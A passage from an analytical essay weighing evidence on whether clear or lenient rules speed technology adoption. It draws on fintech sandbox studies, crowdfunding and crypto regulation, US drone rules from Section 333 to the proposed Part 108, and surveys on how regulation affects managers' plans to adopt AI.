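This evidence doesn't rule out a publicity effect, which should also help unknown firms most. Cornelli and colleagues accept that a marketing effect could be larger for small or young firms and could work alongside certification.

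Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from entering the sandbox, which is the best evidence that advice explains some of the benefit. A case officer has less to teach such a person, while publicity and relief from rules should help all firms about equally. But investors may already trust a founder who knows financial law, in which case the regulator's approval would also add less. The main sample had only 56 firms, so few can have had such a chief executive.

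None of the studies isolates the effect of relief from the rules. A regulator could isolate it by advising every qualified applicant and choosing by lottery which ones may test under a restricted authorisation. The lottery would also remove the problem that better firms are more likely to get in.

### Selection and the firms outside

That problem is central to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The researchers matched each sandbox start-up with another high-growth company founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox start-ups had more employees and raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the matched companies. But the start-ups raised capital more often before they entered the sandbox (19.6% of quarters) than afterwards (16.2%), though the fall was not statistically significant after controlling for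 other factors.

Selection could produce this pattern even if the sandbox had no effect. Suppose start-ups with a strong product raise money in 20% of quarters and those with a weak one do so in 10%. If the FCA admits only the strong ones, participants will raise money twice as often as the firms it turned away, both before and after the test. Matching firms by industry and age doesn't solve this, because the records don't include product quality.

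Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox does more to identify good companies than to improve them. They estimate that the quarterly chance of raising money fell by 1.4 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so their result is consistent with the other study's finding of a 3.1-point rise. With 38 participants in the fundraising sample and 46 in the sample for company size, their study could easily have missed a useful effect. They also suggest that the two studies' results differ partly because the studies controlled for firms' characteristics differently.

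When one more firm in an industry entered the sandbox, the industry had about 9% more new high-growth companies outside the sandbox two quarters later. A year later, about 4% more of the industry's outside companies were raising capital. There was no such relationship in the four quarters before a firm entered, so the FCA doesn't seem to have simply chosen firms from industries that were already booming.

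Firms outside the sandbox had no case officer, restricted authorisation or stamp of approval, but they could follow a precedent. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of the first regulated British platform for selling shares in start-ups to the public, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who started a similar platform afterwards knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method. Similarly, American medical devices that followed the first of their kind got through approval more quickly. Shared clarity about what the regulator would accept is therefore a plausible explanation for the growth outside the sandbox.

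If so, comparing participants with firms that never entered understates the sandbox's effect, because those firms benefited too. A regulator could also spread the benefit further, without admitting more firms, by publishing what it told participants.

There are reasons to be careful, though. Almost a quarter of the participants in the company-size sample were classified under "other information technology and computer service activities", and another fifth under computer programming. Many new companies in those industries have nothing to do with finance and don't need a precedent from the FCA. The analysis also covers only 23 industries for new companies and 18 for fundraising, and the relationship was significant in only some of the quarters that followed. Companies outside the sandbox may have copied a participant's product and not its legal solution. The FCA may also have learned enough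 from the tests to relax its rules for everyone, in which case leniency would explain some of the growth.

### Countries that wrote crowdfunding rules

A new law can change the legal status of a whole industry, while a sandbox affects only a few firms. Crowdfunding, in which many people finance a person or business through a website, is a good example because it spread before most countries had rules for it. People lend money in debt crowdfunding and buy shares in equity crowdfunding.

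Rau (2017), in *Law, Trust, and the Development of Crowdfunding*, compared 152 countries and found no relationship between a country's type of legal system and its crowdfunding volume, but did find one for regulatory quality and control of corruption. Those two measures are broad, however, and a country with good regulators may have rules that are both clearer and less burdensome.

*Sometimes, Always, Never*, a later paper that Rau co-wrote, directly examines what happened when countries introduced explicit crowdfunding rules. It covers 1,603 platforms in 202 countries and territories from 2015 to 2020, when about 50 of these jurisdictions introduced their first rules. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare those 50 or so with jurisdictions that never had such rules and those that already had them.

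Debt crowdfunding grew much faster in countries that introduced rules than in those without them. The researchers put the difference at 115%, but they used a logarithmic scale, on which their estimate would mean that the volume roughly tripled. The growth came from new platforms, and the average platform raised no more than before. The effect was larger where starting a business was expensive, where the government was less stable and where established businesses were more likely to sue newcomers, which fits the theory of the value of waiting.

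It is harder to say that clarity alone caused the growth, because the researchers measured clarity by counting how many matters a country's rules covered. The score for the United States rose from 10 to 37 when the SEC published its final crowdfunding rules in 2015. Many of the items they counted are duties or limits, such as holding a licence, paying for an audit or capping what each person can invest, so a high score can mean strict rules as well as clear ones.

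The results for countries that already had rules suggest the same thing. When those countries added more detail, debt crowdfunding fell by an estimated 35% to 41% relative to countries without rules. The simplest version of this estimate was not statistically significant, and the group included only a handful of countries. Still, the fall is what we would expect if a country's first rules mainly made it clear that firms could operate, while later rules mainly added requirements.

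To separate clarity from strictness, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to rate how strict each country's rules were. They conclude that the growth came from clarity and not just from strictness. This answers the objection that strict rules attracted lenders by making crowdfunding safer. It doesn't fully answer the opposite objection, that the first explicit rules were often lenient compared with what founders had expected. A founder who had feared a ban or full banking regulation learned that a platform would be legal on certain conditions. The ratings cover only the final rules, so they don't measure how strict founders had expected those rules to be.

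The researchers also tried to rule out that governments write rules when they expect crowdfunding to grow. They predicted each country's rules from the rules of its neighbours and of countries with similar crowdfunding markets, and got similar results. This method assumes that other countries' rules affect a country's crowdfunding only by influencing its own rules, which is doubtful because platforms can operate across borders.

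### Where the clear rules were strict

Explicit rules had little effect on equity crowdfunding. The researchers suggest this is because lenders rely on financial figures, which regulators can require, while shareholders care more about a company's prospects. The cost of complying may be another reason.

Until May 2016, the United States banned start-ups from selling shares to the general public through crowdfunding. A special regime then made it legal and set out the conditions, but the cost of the required disclosures still seemed too high for the market to develop, according to an article from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017). *The Promise and Perils of Crowdfunding* reports that equity crowdfunding grew much faster in the UK.

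The pattern reversed for reward crowdfunding, in which backers pay in advance for a product. It flourished in the United States, where the law imposes few compulsory terms on consumer contracts, and hardly existed in the UK, where consumer law was more demanding. Each type of crowdfunding grew faster in the country with lighter rules for it. It is therefore hard to attribute the difference to one country being keener on crowdfunding in general, though other factors could have favoured a different type in each.

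Strict rules can shrink an industry that is already large, as China's crowdfunding market shows. China accounted for 68% of the world's crowdfunding volume over the whole period, but after the government introduced strict new rules, its volume fell dramatically in 2019 and to almost nothing in 2020. Many Chinese platforms had already collapsed in 2018, some of them because of fraud, so lenders had other reasons to leave, but explicit rules didn't keep the industry going.

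An American reform in 2020 comes closer to a test of leniency alone. US law reserves many investments in private companies for "accredited investors", who before the reform qualified mainly by passing fixed tests of income or wealth. That definition was strict but easy to understand. The SEC widened it to include people with certain professional qualifications. *When the Rules Change* (Munteanu, 2025) finds that the number of angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) then rose, as did the amount they invested, employment and the number of new firms. The effects were concentrated in the regions and industries where the reform should have mattered most, so the general investment boom after 2020 is less likely to explain them, though the boom may have been strongest in the same places.

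### How crypto markets reacted to regulatory news

Cryptocurrencies offer a faster test because their prices respond within minutes to news about the law. *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018), an article by Auer and Claessens for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, examined 151 news events between January 2015 and June 2018. When the SEC rejected a proposed bitcoin fund in March 2017, for instance, the price of bitcoin fell 16% in the five minutes around the announcement.

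The reaction depended on what kind of legal status the news pointed to:

| News | Clarity | Strictness | Price of bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Higher | Much higher | Fell sharply |
| Treatment as a security | Higher | Higher | Fell |
| Tailor-made legal framework | Higher | Probably lower than securities law | Rose strongly |
| General warning to the public | Little change | Little change | No significant change |

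The first three kinds of news all made the law clearer to investors, but the price rose only when the clearer rule was likely to be a light one. If clarity mattered most, the price should have risen in all three cases. Auer and Claessens conclude that the market preferred "a defined legal status", but under light regulation. Their evidence that it preferred light regulation is much stronger than their evidence that it preferred a defined status, because they had no case in which the law became clearer while its expected strictness stayed the same.

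The bad news principle could explain the gains from tailor-made frameworks. Anyone who had feared a ban or full securities regulation learned that these outcomes were less likely. The price might have risen just as much if a government had promised never to ban crypto and left all other rules undecided.

The way Auer and Claessens classified the news also makes it hard to separate the effects of clarity and strictness. Their basic scale has "tougher or more sharply defined regulation" at one end and less strict or less defined regulation at the other, so a clearer rule and a stricter one count as the same kind of event. For news about legal status they used a different scale, which counted a tailor-made framework as favourable from the start.

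Prices reflect traders' expectations rather than adoption, but Auer and Claessens also compared bitcoin activity in the 30 days before and after each event. Unfavourable news was followed by fewer transactions and fewer active addresses, the account numbers that roughly indicate how many people use a currency. This seems to conflict with the survey of 108 fintech ventures, in which those more worried about future rules had gone further in adopting blockchain. Both can be true, since a company that has already built its product may continue while its customers hold back.

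When China hinted at strict rules in January 2017, bitcoin trading shifted heavily towards other Asian currencies. A study of China alone would therefore exaggerate how much a strict rule reduced bitcoin use worldwide.

### The American stablecoin law

In July 2025 the United States adopted the GENIUS Act, the kind of tailor-made framework that had pleased traders in the earlier period. It covers stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens, and must publish its holdings every month. It may not pay interest to token holders. In return, a stablecoin that meets these requirements is not a security under the Act, which settles Gensler's dispute with the crypto industry for these tokens.

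Stablecoin use grew after the law passed, but it had been growing quickly before. The total value of stablecoins in circulation rose from roughly $130 billion at the start of 2024 to $200 billion a year later and $300 billion at the end of 2025. It grew by about 54% in the year before the law and 50% in the year the law passed. Total value is an imperfect measure of use because it doesn't reflect how often people spend their tokens.

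Even a sharp acceleration in July 2025 would not have shown that clarity caused it. The law made the rules much more lenient by removing the threat of securities regulation, but it also added duties, and its ban on interest made the tokens less attractive to savers. People also had reason to act before the law passed, since Trump had promised friendlier treatment of crypto during the 2024 campaign and Congress debated the bill for months. Anticipation of the law may therefore have caused some of the growth in early 2025.

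There is also no obvious comparison group. People all over the world use dollar stablecoins, and the company behind the largest one is based outside the United States. Many holders use the tokens to buy and sell other cryptocurrencies, so demand rises with crypto trading. The law, which takes effect in January 2027 at the latest, also left regulators to write many of the detailed requirements. So for most of the period in which stablecoins grew under the new law, issuers knew their product would be legal but not exactly what they would have to do.

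## Drone permits and general drone rules

American policy on commercial drones moved from a near-ban to permits for individual operators, and then to a general rule for simple flights. Complex flights still need individual permission. Commercial use grew a great deal over this period, but the growth could be evidence for either clear rules or lenient ones. Under the general rule, operators know in advance what the law requires, and it requires much less than the permits did.

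People who want a general rule to cover complex flights as well tend to argue that it would bring both certainty and lighter regulation. Michael Robbins, head of the drone and robotics trade association AUVSI, writes in *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* (Inside Unmanned Systems) that such a rule would give businesses "clarity and certainty" and reduce their regulatory burdens. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, stresses reducing burdens, writing in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) that American investment in drones "thrives on less bureaucracy".

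### From a near-ban to single permits

Before 2014 a hobbyist could fly a small drone without FAA approval, but a business needed an airworthiness certificate or a certificate of authorisation to fly the same one. Shermon and Moeen (2019), in *Zooming In or Zooming Out*, describe a slow and costly review, similar to the one for an ordinary aeroplane. *Oh the Drone-Abilities!* (2016), a law journal note, calls the FAA's rules "arguably unenforceable", so it is less clear how strict the near-ban was in practice.

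According to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Aviation Administration Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014), Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace by September 2015. Section 333 of the same law let commercial operators ask for an exemption from the airworthiness requirement. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014 and had granted more than 4,000 by March 2016 and 5,543 by that August.

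Each operator had to file its own petition, naming the drone model and the intended use, even if the FAA had already approved the same model for someone else. In Shermon and Moeen's data, 42% of models received a single exemption and the rest received 50 on average. The FAA can't have learned much about a model from the fiftieth petition to use it. The pilot also needed experience flying crewed aircraft.

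Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2016 complained that the rules were too strict. Gabriel Dobbs of the drone maker Kespry called the conditions on exemptions "commercially impractical" and said that many companies had gone to fly in other countries. The chairman, Cresent Hardy, complained about a lack of clarity, saying that too little FAA guidance had stopped companies in his Nevada district from taking their next steps (House Committee on Small Business, *Opportunity Rising*, 2017).

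Small firms still used the system. AUVSI found that the exemptions covered more than 5,200 businesses, over 90% of which earned less than $1 million a year and had fewer than ten employees. This counts somewhat against the claim that case-by-case permission shuts out small firms, although the figure leaves out those that never applied. The FAA also published the exemptions, so a newcomer could copy a successful petition. Getting permission was therefore probably more predictable by 2016 than in 2014, though no less burdensome.

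### The general rule of 2016

Part 107, the FAA's general rule for drones under 55 pounds, took effect on 29 August 2016. It allowed commercial flights in daylight, within the pilot's sight and away from bystanders. Operators could ask for a waiver to go beyond these limits.

| | Section 333 exemption | Part 107 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | FAA decides on each petition | None for flights within the limits | Clarity and strictness |
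| Pilot | Experience of flying crewed aircraft | Written test | Strictness |
| FAA has approved the model for another firm | Operator must still petition | Makes no difference | Strictness |

The final rule was also more lenient than the FAA's proposal. Dobbs told the hearing that drone companies had worked with the agency to remove many of the proposal's restrictions. Firms that had expected the proposed version therefore got certainty and more lenient rules at the same time.

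Suppose the FAA had made the old system clearer but changed nothing else, by publishing a checklist and promising an exemption to anyone who met it. A wedding photographer who could earn an extra $3,000 from aerial pictures would still have had to learn to fly an aeroplane, which might cost $10,000, and so would not have bought a drone.

Now suppose the FAA had changed only the strictness, by dropping the flying requirement but continuing to decide each case unpredictably. If a petition cost $500 and had an even chance of success, the photographer's expected gain would be

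0.5 × 3,000 − 500 = $1,000.

So the photographer would apply, and could wait for the answer before buying anything. A delivery company has much more to lose from a refusal if it has to build a depot and develop its own aircraft before it can apply. Leniency should matter more than certainty for simple flights with a cheap drone, while certainty should matter more for complex flights.

### Counting pilots and aircraft

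There were 20,362 certified remote pilots at the end of 2016, four months after Part 107 took effect, and 116,027 at the end of 2018. By the end of 2025 the FAA had issued 493,396 certificates, over 70,000 of them that year. The registry of aircraft under Part 107 held 424,516 active entries.

These figures can't show that clarity caused the growth, because the most obvious barrier to fall was a strict requirement. About 78% of remote pilots hold no traditional pilot's certificate. That is

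0.78 × 493,396 = about 385,000 people,

few of whom would have qualified to fly under a Section 333 exemption. Some might have trained as pilots if they had needed to, and the certificate doesn't prove that its holder flies for business. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of them had simply been waiting for clearer rules. Over 90% of those who take the written test pass it.

Some of the early rise also came from the certificate being new in August 2016. Existing pilots could get it by taking an online course, and some of the first 20,362 holders had probably been flying drones commercially under exemptions for a year or more.

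Drones were improving regardless of the rule. Shermon and Moeen credit the industry's growth partly to cheap off-the-shelf kits and to the small electronic parts that smartphone makers had made common. Part 107 applied to the whole country from the same day, so researchers can't use American states without the rule to estimate how much growth better technology would have produced on its own.

The registry is an unreliable measure of business use. When the FAA surveyed Part 107 operators about their flying in 2025, 65.5% had made at least one non-recreational flight, 26.7% had flown only for recreation and the rest had not flown. The size of the fleet also depends on how the FAA treats lapsed registrations. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in February 2026 that the FAA had forecast in 2025 more than a million commercial drones by the end of that year. Counting every registration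 ever made gives 1,074,451, about two and a half times the active total.

Growth has been slower than the FAA once expected. At the 2016 hearing, AUVSI's then president cited an FAA estimate that more than 600,000 commercial drones could be flying within a year. Nine years later, the active registry was still well short of that. Even under settled rules, adoption depends on people having a use for drones. New registrations seem to have peaked in 2024, at about 11,300 a month, after the rule had been clear and fairly light for eight years.

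### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The most valuable uses, such as delivering parcels or inspecting a long pipeline, require flying a drone out of its operator's sight. These flights still need a waiver or another individual approval. Night flights once did too, and Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways from the Latest Major Study on Regulating Drones* reports that getting a night waiver could take months. The FAA replaced many of those waivers with a general rule in 2021.

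Applicants for waivers are unlikely to succeed. Robbins reports that the FAA approved 809 waivers of all kinds in 2024, up 256% from 2023, and that 203 of them were for flights beyond the pilot's sight. AUVSI estimates that the approval rate rose from 9% to 19%. These figures imply that applications grew by about 70%, from roughly 2,500 to 4,300, and that the rest of the increase in approvals came from the higher approval rate.

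At a 9% approval rate, an average applicant should apply only if the waiver is worth more than 11 times the cost of the application, and at 19%, only if it is worth a little over five times the cost. Such low rates suggest unclear as well as strict requirements, because firms that knew they would fail would not apply. In 2023 the GAO examined how the FAA dealt with drone operators and recommended that the agency explain more clearly how applicants can meet the requirements. The FAA said in August 2025 that it had improved its website and made a video about waivers.

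The approval rate might have doubled because applicants understood the requirements better or because the FAA relaxed them. The figures fit either explanation.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, published a report in June 2025 on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight (BVLOS). Its main finding, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, is that approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The FAA achieved this growth through waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates, without relying on a general rule. But relatively few firms benefited. By October 2024 the agency had issued 190 waivers for such flights to 134 operators, according to McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025).

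The approvals, though far more common than before, also left most of the cost in place. In BEYOND, an FAA trial programme somewhat like a regulatory sandbox, participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight. In about 98% of them, other people on the ground watched the drone or the sky around it. A company that has to post observers along a pipeline saves much less than one that can send the drone alone.

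The law was only one reason for using observers. All the lead participants said that technical problems and the lack of a traffic management system for drones also held them back. The 98% figure may also be wrong. One operator told the auditors that it had flown without observers, although the FAA's records showed that it had used them. Two participants made 95% of the flights beyond the pilot's sight, so a mistake about either of them could change the figure greatly.

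Companies that deliver packages usually need an air carrier certificate as well. The inspector general found that the average processing time had fallen from 2.5 years to between six and eight months, though this is based on only six certificates. If a company discounts future revenue by 10% a year, getting a certificate after seven months instead of 2.5 years makes that revenue worth about 20% more today, a large benefit from faster decisions alone. The first applicants may have waited longest because the FAA had never certified a drone airline before, just as the first medical device of its kind waits longest for approval.

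The auditors also found that the FAA had stopped collecting data on the social and economic benefits of the flights because its rule-writing team had decided it no longer needed the data. This makes it much harder to study what speeds adoption. The number of flights can rise because companies are running useful services or because they are running more tests, and data on costs, customers and income would have helped to distinguish the two. The FAA agreed to write a policy on using such data in future assessments.

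### Waiting for Part 108

In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency published the proposal, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost a year late. The final rule is due by 7 December 2026. The FAA had not published it by 3 December, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a White House office had been reviewing it since July.

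The proposal would relax some requirements and tighten others. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that approved operators could fly in many places without asking permission each time, and that their pilots would no longer need an FAA certificate. In return, each operator would have to train its own staff, appoint a safety supervisor and assign coordinators to monitor flights. Drones over the most crowded areas would have to detect other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position.

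The proposal could leave companies that use Chinese drones worse off, because it would require an agreement between the United States and the country where the drone was made. Critics describe this condition as a backdoor ban on manufacturers such as DJI. If the final rule keeps it, comparing operators with Chinese and non-Chinese fleets could be an unusually good test of how strictness affects growth. Both groups would gain the same clarity, but only the first would have to replace its aircraft. A difference in their later growth would mostly reflect strictness, as long as researchers could allow for the other American restrictions on Chinese drones.

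The FAA thinks some operators may be waiting for the permanent rules. Its evidence comes from drones over 55 pounds, which Part 107 does not cover. New exemptions for these drones have declined, and imports of them fell from 5,144 in 2024 to 3,787 in 2025. This would fit the theory of the value of waiting, because large drones are expensive and a new rule could make them unusable.

However, new registrations of large drones rose by 70% in 2025, to 4,753. Imports from China fell by 2,871, more than twice the total decline in imports, which suggests that the cause was trade and security policy. The import data also include 2,113 "large" drones from Thailand and Croatia with average declared values of $64 and $36, which are hardly plausible for aircraft of that size. Some operators may well be waiting, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

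### Europe's earlier rule for complex flights

The European Union has had a general framework for flights beyond sight for longer. Its common drone rules, which divide flights by risk, have applied since the end of 2020. Since January 2024, operators have been able to make some flights beyond sight by declaring that they meet a published "standard scenario" instead of applying for an individual authorisation.

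The standard scenario is clear but narrow. The operator must keep bystanders out of the area below, and the drone can go no more than one kilometre from the pilot, or two kilometres if observers help. Longer flights generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. If European companies had rushed to use the scenario, it would have been good evidence that certainty speeds adoption, because the scenario is much more predictable than an American waiver but not especially lenient.

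The official registers aren't directly comparable, because the EU mostly registers operators, while Part 107 requires a separate registration for each aircraft. The war in Ukraine has complicated the comparison further. *From Toys to Tactics* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, notes that European and German law often treats drones as controlled goods, which creates legal problems for makers and exporters whose products could have a military use. European drone companies therefore face uncertainty that doesn't come from the flight rules.

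### Research on drone firms

There is little causal evidence on how drone rules affected adoption. The best data come from the Section 333 petitions, which record who wanted to fly which model and for what purpose. Shermon and Moeen used them to study why some manufacturers build specialised drones and others build general ones. They argue that founders from an industry that could use drones, such as farming or film-making, are more likely to design for that industry. They did not try to measure the effect of the exemptions.

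Their account does suggest one way strict rules could slow adoption. Early restrictions limited commercial flying, so manufacturers knew little for certain about what customers wanted. Forecasts of the drone market in the early 2020s ranged from $12 billion to $127 billion. This supports Thierer's argument for trial and error, and it also means that firms in those years were unsure about much more than the law.

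*Regulation in nascent industries* (Herbst, 2021), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, is more directly relevant to the dispute. One of its three studies examines how regulatory uncertainty affected innovation by start-ups and established firms in the American drone industry. The others cover how firms engage with regulators and how collaboration with regulators relates to approval for market entry. In another dissertation, *Entrepreneurial Firms and Nonmarket Strategy*, Palubinskas (2020) argues that regulation often redirects what drone start-ups invent. Both dissertations are about firms that supply drones and drone services, so they provide little evidence on how quickly customers adopted the technology.

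Research on lobbying hints that the drone industry wanted fewer restrictions. Columbia Business School describes a study in which drone trade associations lobbied a state harder after their peers had won the same deregulation elsewhere. Hiring state lobbyists made it more likely that state law would override a restrictive local rule. Such a law also makes the rules easier to know, because it replaces many local rules with one, but the associations were paying to remove restrictions.

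Researchers could make more use of the 55-pound limit by comparing drones just below it, which came under Part 107 in 2016, with slightly heavier ones, which still needed individual exemptions. This would control for some of the improvement in technology that affected both groups, but it would not separate the effect of a predictable rule from the effect of a more lenient one.

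## How rules affect ordinary firms' use of AI

Most firms buy AI rather than develop it. Because they can usually cancel a subscription, they have less reason than developers to wait for settled rules. But rules could still discourage a shop from buying a forecasting tool if using it means assessing it for bias or risking a lawsuit.

### An experiment with American managers

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) showed more than a thousand American managers descriptions of different AI rules and asked how much AI they planned to use. They assigned the descriptions at random, so differences between the groups should reflect what the managers had read. Reading about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but also made them less willing to adopt AI.

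*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft by the same four researchers, describes the online survey they ran in August 2019 with managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They excluded non-managers, firms with fewer than 50 employees and people who admitted to not paying full attention, which left 1,245 managers. All of them read a paragraph about the benefits of AI. The control group then read that businesses need to think about bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law, while four other groups each read about one kind of rule. The managers then gave the number of business processes, from zero to "ten or more", in which they would adopt AI in the following year. The average was 3.4.

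| Rule described | Content | Change in planned processes |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Firms must disclose how their AI works and its impact on safety, bias and privacy | −0.55 (16%) |
| Agency rules | The approach of the industry's own regulator | −0.39 (11%), not statistically significant |
| Existing law | Firms can already be liable for negligence or discrimination | −0.62 (18%) |
| Privacy law | California's new duties on personal data | −0.44 (13%) |

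Lee and colleagues conclude that agency rules reduce adoption less than a general law does. But the two estimated effects differ by only 0.17 of a process, and each has a margin of error of about half a process either way, so agency rules could have had no effect or a larger effect than the general law.

### Clarity, leniency or familiarity

If the gap is real, there are at least three possible reasons for it. Lee and colleagues suggest one about clarity, since the description of the general law didn't name the agency that would enforce it, and one about leniency, since they think a focus on one industry lowers the cost of regulation. The third is that managers were less alarmed by a regulator they already knew.

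The agency descriptions differed by industry, so the results for each industry help distinguish between these explanations. The percentages are converted from the draft's logarithmic estimates.

| Industry | What managers read about their agency | Effect of agency rules | Effect of general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | The FDA will approve AI products before sale, and later changes to them | −3% | −16% |
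| Transport | The road safety agency prefers voluntary guidance and wants to remove barriers | +5% | +7% |
| Retail | The Federal Trade Commission will "likely" require firms to assess and disclose the impact of their AI | −21% | −21% |

The overall gap comes entirely from healthcare. In retail both descriptions reduced planned adoption by about a fifth, and in transport neither had a significant effect. The transport result is weak evidence for leniency, because the general law, existing law and privacy law had no significant effect on transport managers either. These managers may have been keen on AI, or there may have been too few of them (about 230, spread over five groups) to reveal an effect.

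In healthcare, the FDA's approach was more lenient than the general law for some managers, even though approval before sale is a heavier duty than disclosure. The FDA would approve products that firms sell, while the general law also covered firms that merely use AI. The FDA's plan therefore placed no duty on a hospital manager who wanted software to schedule nurses. A supporter of regulatory certainty could argue that managers accepted a demanding rule because it came from a known regulator with a definite procedure, but the rule was not demanding for managers like this one.

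Familiarity with the FDA, which people in healthcare have dealt with for years, may also explain the result, although reminding managers of negligence and discrimination law, which are also familiar, produced the largest fall. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each description changed the duty, the enforcer and the wording at once. A better test would show two groups of hospital managers the same FDA duty and give only one group a checklist for meeting it.

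The effect of existing law is the most interesting result for the dispute over certainty, because the reminder added no new duty. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI. The description does sound uncertain, since it told managers that the law "may require" care and that a firm "could face liability" over hiring decisions. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, argues that clearer rules for each sector could therefore encourage firms that have yet to adopt AI.

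Telling managers about a rule can slow adoption even when the rule doesn't change. Some managers may have planned more adoption while assuming that no law covered their use of AI, and then learned that they could be sued. They would have come to see the law as stricter, and a clearer statement of the same liability might have worried them just as much.

### Small firms and large ones

The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with yearly revenue below $10 million. Each of the four descriptions reduced these firms' planned adoption by 16% to 22%. For larger firms the falls ranged from 2% to 11%, and none was statistically significant. This fits the argument that working out what a law means costs a small firm relatively more, but fits the argument about compliance costs equally well.

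The wording of the general law probably exaggerated the effect on small firms. The description managers read was based on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that covered firms with yearly receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. Most firms with revenue below $10 million would have been exempt, but managers read only that "firms that are using or selling AI-related products" would have to comply and that the law should take effect in 2020. The bill stalled in Congress (Larsen and Lee, 2022, *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*). Small firms were therefore reacting to a stricter law than the actual bill, and a sentence about the exemption might have removed much of their concern.

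### From plans to behaviour

Part of the fall in planned AI use may only be a delay, because three of the four groups read about rules that were due, at least for some industries, in 2020, the year they were planning for. The budget answers fit this idea. Managers' planned total spending on AI did not fall significantly after any of the descriptions. Those who read about the general law gave about three percentage points more of the budget to developing an AI strategy, which normally took about 15%, and less to training staff. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because managers who read about existing law, which was already in force, also planned to use less AI.

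Worrying news unrelated to regulation can also change managers' stated plans. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed about 2,000 British and American managers in November 2025. Those who watched a two-minute video about AI replacing workers scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on intended adoption and advocacy of AI than those who watched a neutral one. In the earlier experiment, the description of a general law lowered planned adoption by about 0.2 standard deviations. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but a brief warning about jobs seems to affect plans at least as much as a brief description of a law. Neither study tracked what managers did afterwards.

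Another problem is that the data are from 2019, when the managers were thinking about machine learning, image recognition and language processing, often as projects that needed specialists. A manager today may be deciding whether to pay for a chatbot that half the staff already use. About three-quarters of the managers surveyed by Merritt and colleagues said their teams used AI at least weekly, which makes it harder for a paragraph about the law to change their plans.

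The 2019 answers are also puzzling because about 77% of the managers said their business already used machine learning. Even in 2023, only 8.1% of EU firms with at least ten employees used any AI, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Even allowing for the larger American firms in the sample, either these managers worked at unusual companies or many of them defined machine learning very broadly. The experiment is good evidence that news about rules makes managers more cautious, but it doesn't reliably show how many firms a real law would deter.

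### Why European firms decided against AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI but don't use it for their reasons. In 2025, 53.6% of them cited a lack of clarity about the legal consequences and 70.3% a lack of expertise. These percentages are easy to misread as shares of all firms. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, explains that the group answering was only 11.1% of the EU firms covered by the survey. Another 20% already used AI, which leaves about 69% that had never considered it. To get the share of all firms that cite legal doubts, one multiplies:

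0.536 × 11.1% = 6.0%.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that considered it, 2024 | Share of firms that considered it, 2025 | Share of all firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Data protection concerns | 48.8% | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful | 20.7% | 17.8% | 2.0% |

Both denominators are valid. The larger figures show what holds back firms that are close to adopting AI, while the smaller ones help to estimate how much adoption could rise if governments removed one obstacle. If the EU made the law perfectly clear and every firm with legal doubts then adopted AI, the share of firms using it would rise from 20% to 26%.

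Even that is too optimistic, because firms could give several reasons. A firm that lacks both legal clarity and anyone able to run the software still can't adopt. At most 29.7% of the firms that considered AI could have had legal doubts without also lacking expertise, since all the others cited expertise. As a share of all firms, that is

(1 − 0.703) × 11.1% = 3.3%.

Legal clarity without help with skills might therefore lead at most about one firm in thirty to adopt AI. This upper limit applies only to firms that considered AI and rejected it. Some of the 69% may never have considered AI because they assumed the law made it risky, and some existing users might use it for more tasks if they were surer of their legal position, but nobody asked either group about its reasons.

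The survey also can't show whether unclear rules or strict ones do more to discourage firms from using AI. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* lists eight possible reasons, from cost to ethical concerns, and none of them is that the rules are clear but demand too much. A manager who finds the law too strict might tick cost, data protection or legal consequences. Concern about breaching data protection law is especially ambiguous, because it could come from not understanding the GDPR or from understanding it well.

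### Which firms have legal doubts

Legal doubts are more common among larger firms. Markeviciute reports that 7.5% of all firms with 50 to 249 employees cited them, and 8.1% of those with 250 or more. More than half of the large firms already use AI, so the 8.1% amounts to about 18% of the large firms that don't. Among firms of all sizes that don't use AI, the share is about 7%.

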